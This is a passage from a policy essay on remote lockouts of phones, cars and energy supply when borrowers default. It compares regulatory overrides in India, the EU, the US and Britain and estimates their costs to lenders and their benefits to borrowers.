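The Reserve Bank has responded with a ban on using personal data and a clause on certification. According to ThePrint's *RBI bars banks from disabling mobile devices of defaulting borrowers* (2026), the bank accepted a suggestion to keep unreliable locking software off the market by requiring approval from the device's manufacturer or the operating system's owner. But the clause applies only where such certification is "provided". Certification also shows what the software can do when it is approved, whereas Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan were worried that a rogue employee or a hacker would misuse it later.

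Another protection in the May draft was gone by August. It barred a lender from passing a case to its collectors while the borrower had an open complaint about the debt. FIDC objected that borrowers could file repeated complaints to avoid collectors. *RBI Proposes Uniform Recovery Norms Across All Lenders*, a law firm's note (Thakkar, Singh and Ranavat, 2026), raised the same objection, because the pause applied whether or not the complaint had merit.

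The objection is sound if the pause has no time limit, but dropping the pause leaves a borrower whose payment went astray with nothing to stop the lock while she disputes it. Allowing one pause per missed instalment, ending as soon as an employee has checked the ledger, would have met most of the objection. Even the May version might not have helped her, because it covered only handing the case to an employee or agency, and software can send a lock command without either.

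### What a two-day wrongful lock costs the lender

If a lender wrongly locks a phone for two days, it owes ₹250 an hour for 48 hours, or ₹12,000. On FIDC's typical loan, that is nearly half the amount borrowed and almost five instalments. If the lock was correct but the lender released it two days late, it owes either ₹12,000 or ₹11,750, because the directions are unclear about whether the first hour after payment counts.

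The payment reaches its cap of ₹25,000 after 100 hours, a little over four days. A month-long lock would cost the lender ₹180,000 without the cap, but with it the lender pays the same as for a five-day lock. The lender therefore loses its financial reason to hurry when the borrower most needs the phone unlocked. The cap also gives the least protection to people with the cheapest phones, who may have no other device.

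The sum of ₹12,000 is still large enough to change what lenders do before a lock. If checking the ledger and call notes costs ₹100 and catches 80% of errors, the check pays for itself once about 1% of planned locks are wrong (100 ÷ (0.8 × 12,000)). Borrowers don't need to sue to get the payment, and if the lender refuses to pay, they can complain to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman for free.

FIDC objected to the hourly rate partly because some delays are outside the lender's control, for example when a phone is offline and can't receive the unlock command. The final text excuses those delays. That is fair when the borrower has switched the phone off, but less fair when the lender chose a design that needs a connection to unlock. The directions don't distinguish the two cases.

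### Speed assistance that the driver can overrule

The European Union lets drivers override automatic speed assistance without conditions. Under its General Safety Regulation, every new car sold since July 2024 has had intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and responds if the driver exceeds it. The carmaker can choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a system that holds the speed down. With any of these, the driver must still be able to go faster, for instance by pressing the pedal harder. She can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

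One reason to let drivers override a speed limiter is that the system makes mistakes. If it has the right limit for 95% of the distance driven, a driver who covers 200 miles a week would have the wrong limit for ten of them. A car that would not go above 30 miles an hour on a motorway would be a hazard. The driver can see the road sign, so she is a better judge than the software at that moment.

The override weakens the system because drivers who dislike the warnings can silence them on every trip. But speeding is still illegal, and police can fine drivers who use the override to speed. Washington State's limiter allows only three overrides a month because courts and the licensing authority impose it on people whom ordinary penalties have failed to stop. It can therefore be reasonable to give the public unlimited overrides of the same function while limiting them for a few drivers with a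 record.

### The US mandate on impaired driving

Section 24220 of the US infrastructure law of 2021 orders the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers. The system must work passively, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube. It can monitor the person's driving, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation.

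The law doesn't require a remote switch or give police or any other part of government a way to stop a car. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) rejects social media claims that the government will be able to turn off any 2027 model at will. NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule, and the law gives carmakers at least two years to comply once the rule is issued. Even a rule issued in December 2026 wouldn't bind them until at least December 2028.

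The worry about being wrongly stopped is better founded. The statute doesn't mention an emergency override, so NHTSA would have to decide whether to allow one. Suppose 200 million drivers each start their cars twice a day, one trip in 200 involves a drunk driver, and the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one sober trip in 10,000. It would stop about 1.8 million drunk trips and 40,000 sober ones each day. Only about 2% of the stops would be wrong, but some of the sober people stopped would be on their way to a hospital.

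An unconditional override would let those 40,000 drive, but it would also let drunk drivers drive. It would be better to let a driver who believes the car is wrong take a breath test that only a sober person would pass. A lender could handle disputed payments the same way, by releasing the car for a week when the borrower uploads a bank receipt. The borrower can't easily fake a receipt without committing fraud, and the lender can check it before the week is out.

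### Limits on cutting off household energy

Energy regulators have dealt with overrides for longer than phone or car lenders have. They mostly restrict disconnection for certain people and at certain times of year, and preserve a small amount of supply. In Britain, suppliers may not disconnect pensioners who live alone, or only with other pensioners or children, between October and March.

British energy suppliers rarely disconnect anyone outright, because they can move customers in debt to prepayment, which stops the supply when the credit runs out. Suppliers can make the switch remotely on a smart meter, so it resembles a lockout. In early 2023, *The Times* revealed that agents for British Gas had been breaking into vulnerable customers' homes to fit prepayment meters. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has since barred suppliers from imposing prepayment on some households, including those with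 a child under two or someone who depends on powered medical equipment.

Households on prepayment meters also have a limited override of their own. Suppliers must offer emergency credit, usually a few pounds, that the customer can use when the balance reaches zero. They must also keep the supply on overnight and at weekends, when shops that sell top-ups may be closed. The customer repays all of this with the next top-up.

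Utility shutoff rules in the United States vary by state. Wisconsin utilities may not cut off a home's heating between November 1 and April 15. In Pennsylvania, a doctor's certificate postpones a shutoff for up to 30 days. This works well for chronic illness but badly for sudden illness, because the patient needs an appointment first.

Arizona's regulator stopped summer power shutoffs in 2019 because Stephanie Pullman, a 72-year-old woman, had died the previous September after her utility, Arizona Public Service, cut off her power on a 107°F day. She had paid $125 of a $176 bill. A calendar rule like this would have protected her without her having to ask for help, which people who are ill, ashamed or confused often don't do.

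### Five cases

| Situation | Override held by the user | Override held by the lender's staff | Functions that never lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency at 2 a.m. | Works at once, if she knows about it | Works only if someone answers | Enough to call for help, but no use in a car that won't start |
| Disputed payment | Buys a day or two | Needed, since only the lender can correct its ledger | Limit the harm while she waits |
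| No network | Works if the device stores the code | The unlock command can't arrive | Keep working |
| Flight from an abuser | Works without telling anyone | Requires her to explain herself to a stranger | Keep her phone useful |
| Borrower avoiding payment | Fails unless it is limited | Staff can refuse | Weaken the lock if they cover most of what she needs |

Borrowers should be able to override a lockout themselves in a medical emergency. This would have let Mary Bolender start her van in seconds, without the lender's approval. The override shouldn't require proof, because nobody can get a doctor's letter at two in the morning. Borrowers do need to know it exists, which the Arkansas borrower with the keypad device didn't. Printing the instructions on the warning notice or showing them on the locked screen would solve this at almost no cost.

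**Disputed payment.** A 24-hour override is too short to sort out money credited to the wrong account, so the lock should stay off until an employee has checked the ledger. India's hourly payment gives the lender a reason to check quickly, at least for the first four days.

A car in an underground garage without a network connection can't receive a lender's release. A networked device can store a few emergency starts that need no signal, as with the older keypads. A lender that locks phones for staying offline too long should first show a warning on the screen.

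**Flight from an abuser.** The woman whose lender tracked her car after she fled to a shelter needed to leave without asking permission. A staff override would have required her to disclose the abuse, and an abuser who knows the account details could phone the same staff and ask where the car is. A user override avoids this, but it is dangerous if it sends an alert to a shared account. The lender should send alerts only to the driver and should never treat the use of an override as a reason to locate the car. For phones, India's ban on using location data for recovery removes part of the danger of being tracked. If the loan is in the abuser's name, he can also stop paying and let the lender lock her out.

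A borrower who could override the lockout every day could keep driving without paying. Limiting the number of overrides prevents most of this. Nevada, for example, allows two 24-hour periods in each payment cycle, so a borrower who refuses to pay gains only two days per cycle. Staff can allow more time for a borrower with a good reason and refuse one who has repeatedly made up the same emergency.

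No single answer passes all five tests, so a lender needs a combination that suits the product. For a car, the first option should be a couple of starts a month that the borrower can use without giving a reason, with staff available for anything longer. For phones and electricity, lenders can rely mainly on protected functions of the kind suggested earlier, because the people most at risk from a power cut may be unable to press a button or make a call. India's list of protected phone functions should include internet access, which it left out, or at least the apps a borrower needs to pay and to reach her employer.

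A public body should set these minimums and the waiting period. The override shouldn't depend entirely on the lender's staff, because Pettit's objection to discretionary power applies to them too.

### What does an override cost in repayment?

Nobody appears to have directly measured how overrides affect repayment. In the Ugandan trial, the share of families who repaid in full was 19 percentage points lower without a lock. That gives an outer limit for the effect, because a loan with an unlimited override would be much like one without a lock.

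A limited override costs far less. Suppose a lender has 100 late borrowers who each owe $400, and a month-long lock gets 25 more of them to pay, which brings in $10,000. If two override days in 30 weaken the lock in proportion, the lender collects about $667 less, or $6.67 per late borrower. The hospital trip in the earlier example was worth $2,000 to the borrower, so the override is worth its cost if at least one late borrower in 300 has such an emergency during the month. If the borrower could have taken a $100 taxi instead, at least one in 15 would need to have such an emergency.

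The proportional assumption could be wrong in either direction. Borrowers will save the override for the days when they most need the car, so two days may relieve more than a fifteenth of the pressure. But some will use those days to work, which can bring them closer to paying. The borrower with $160 who earned $80 a shift would have $320 after two override days, one shift short of her $400 instalment.

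An override resembles the missed-payment allowance in the model of Mexican phone loans, except that the borrower uses it after the lock has started. A lender could find the right number of override days by randomly giving some late borrowers two a month and others four, then comparing what each group repays.
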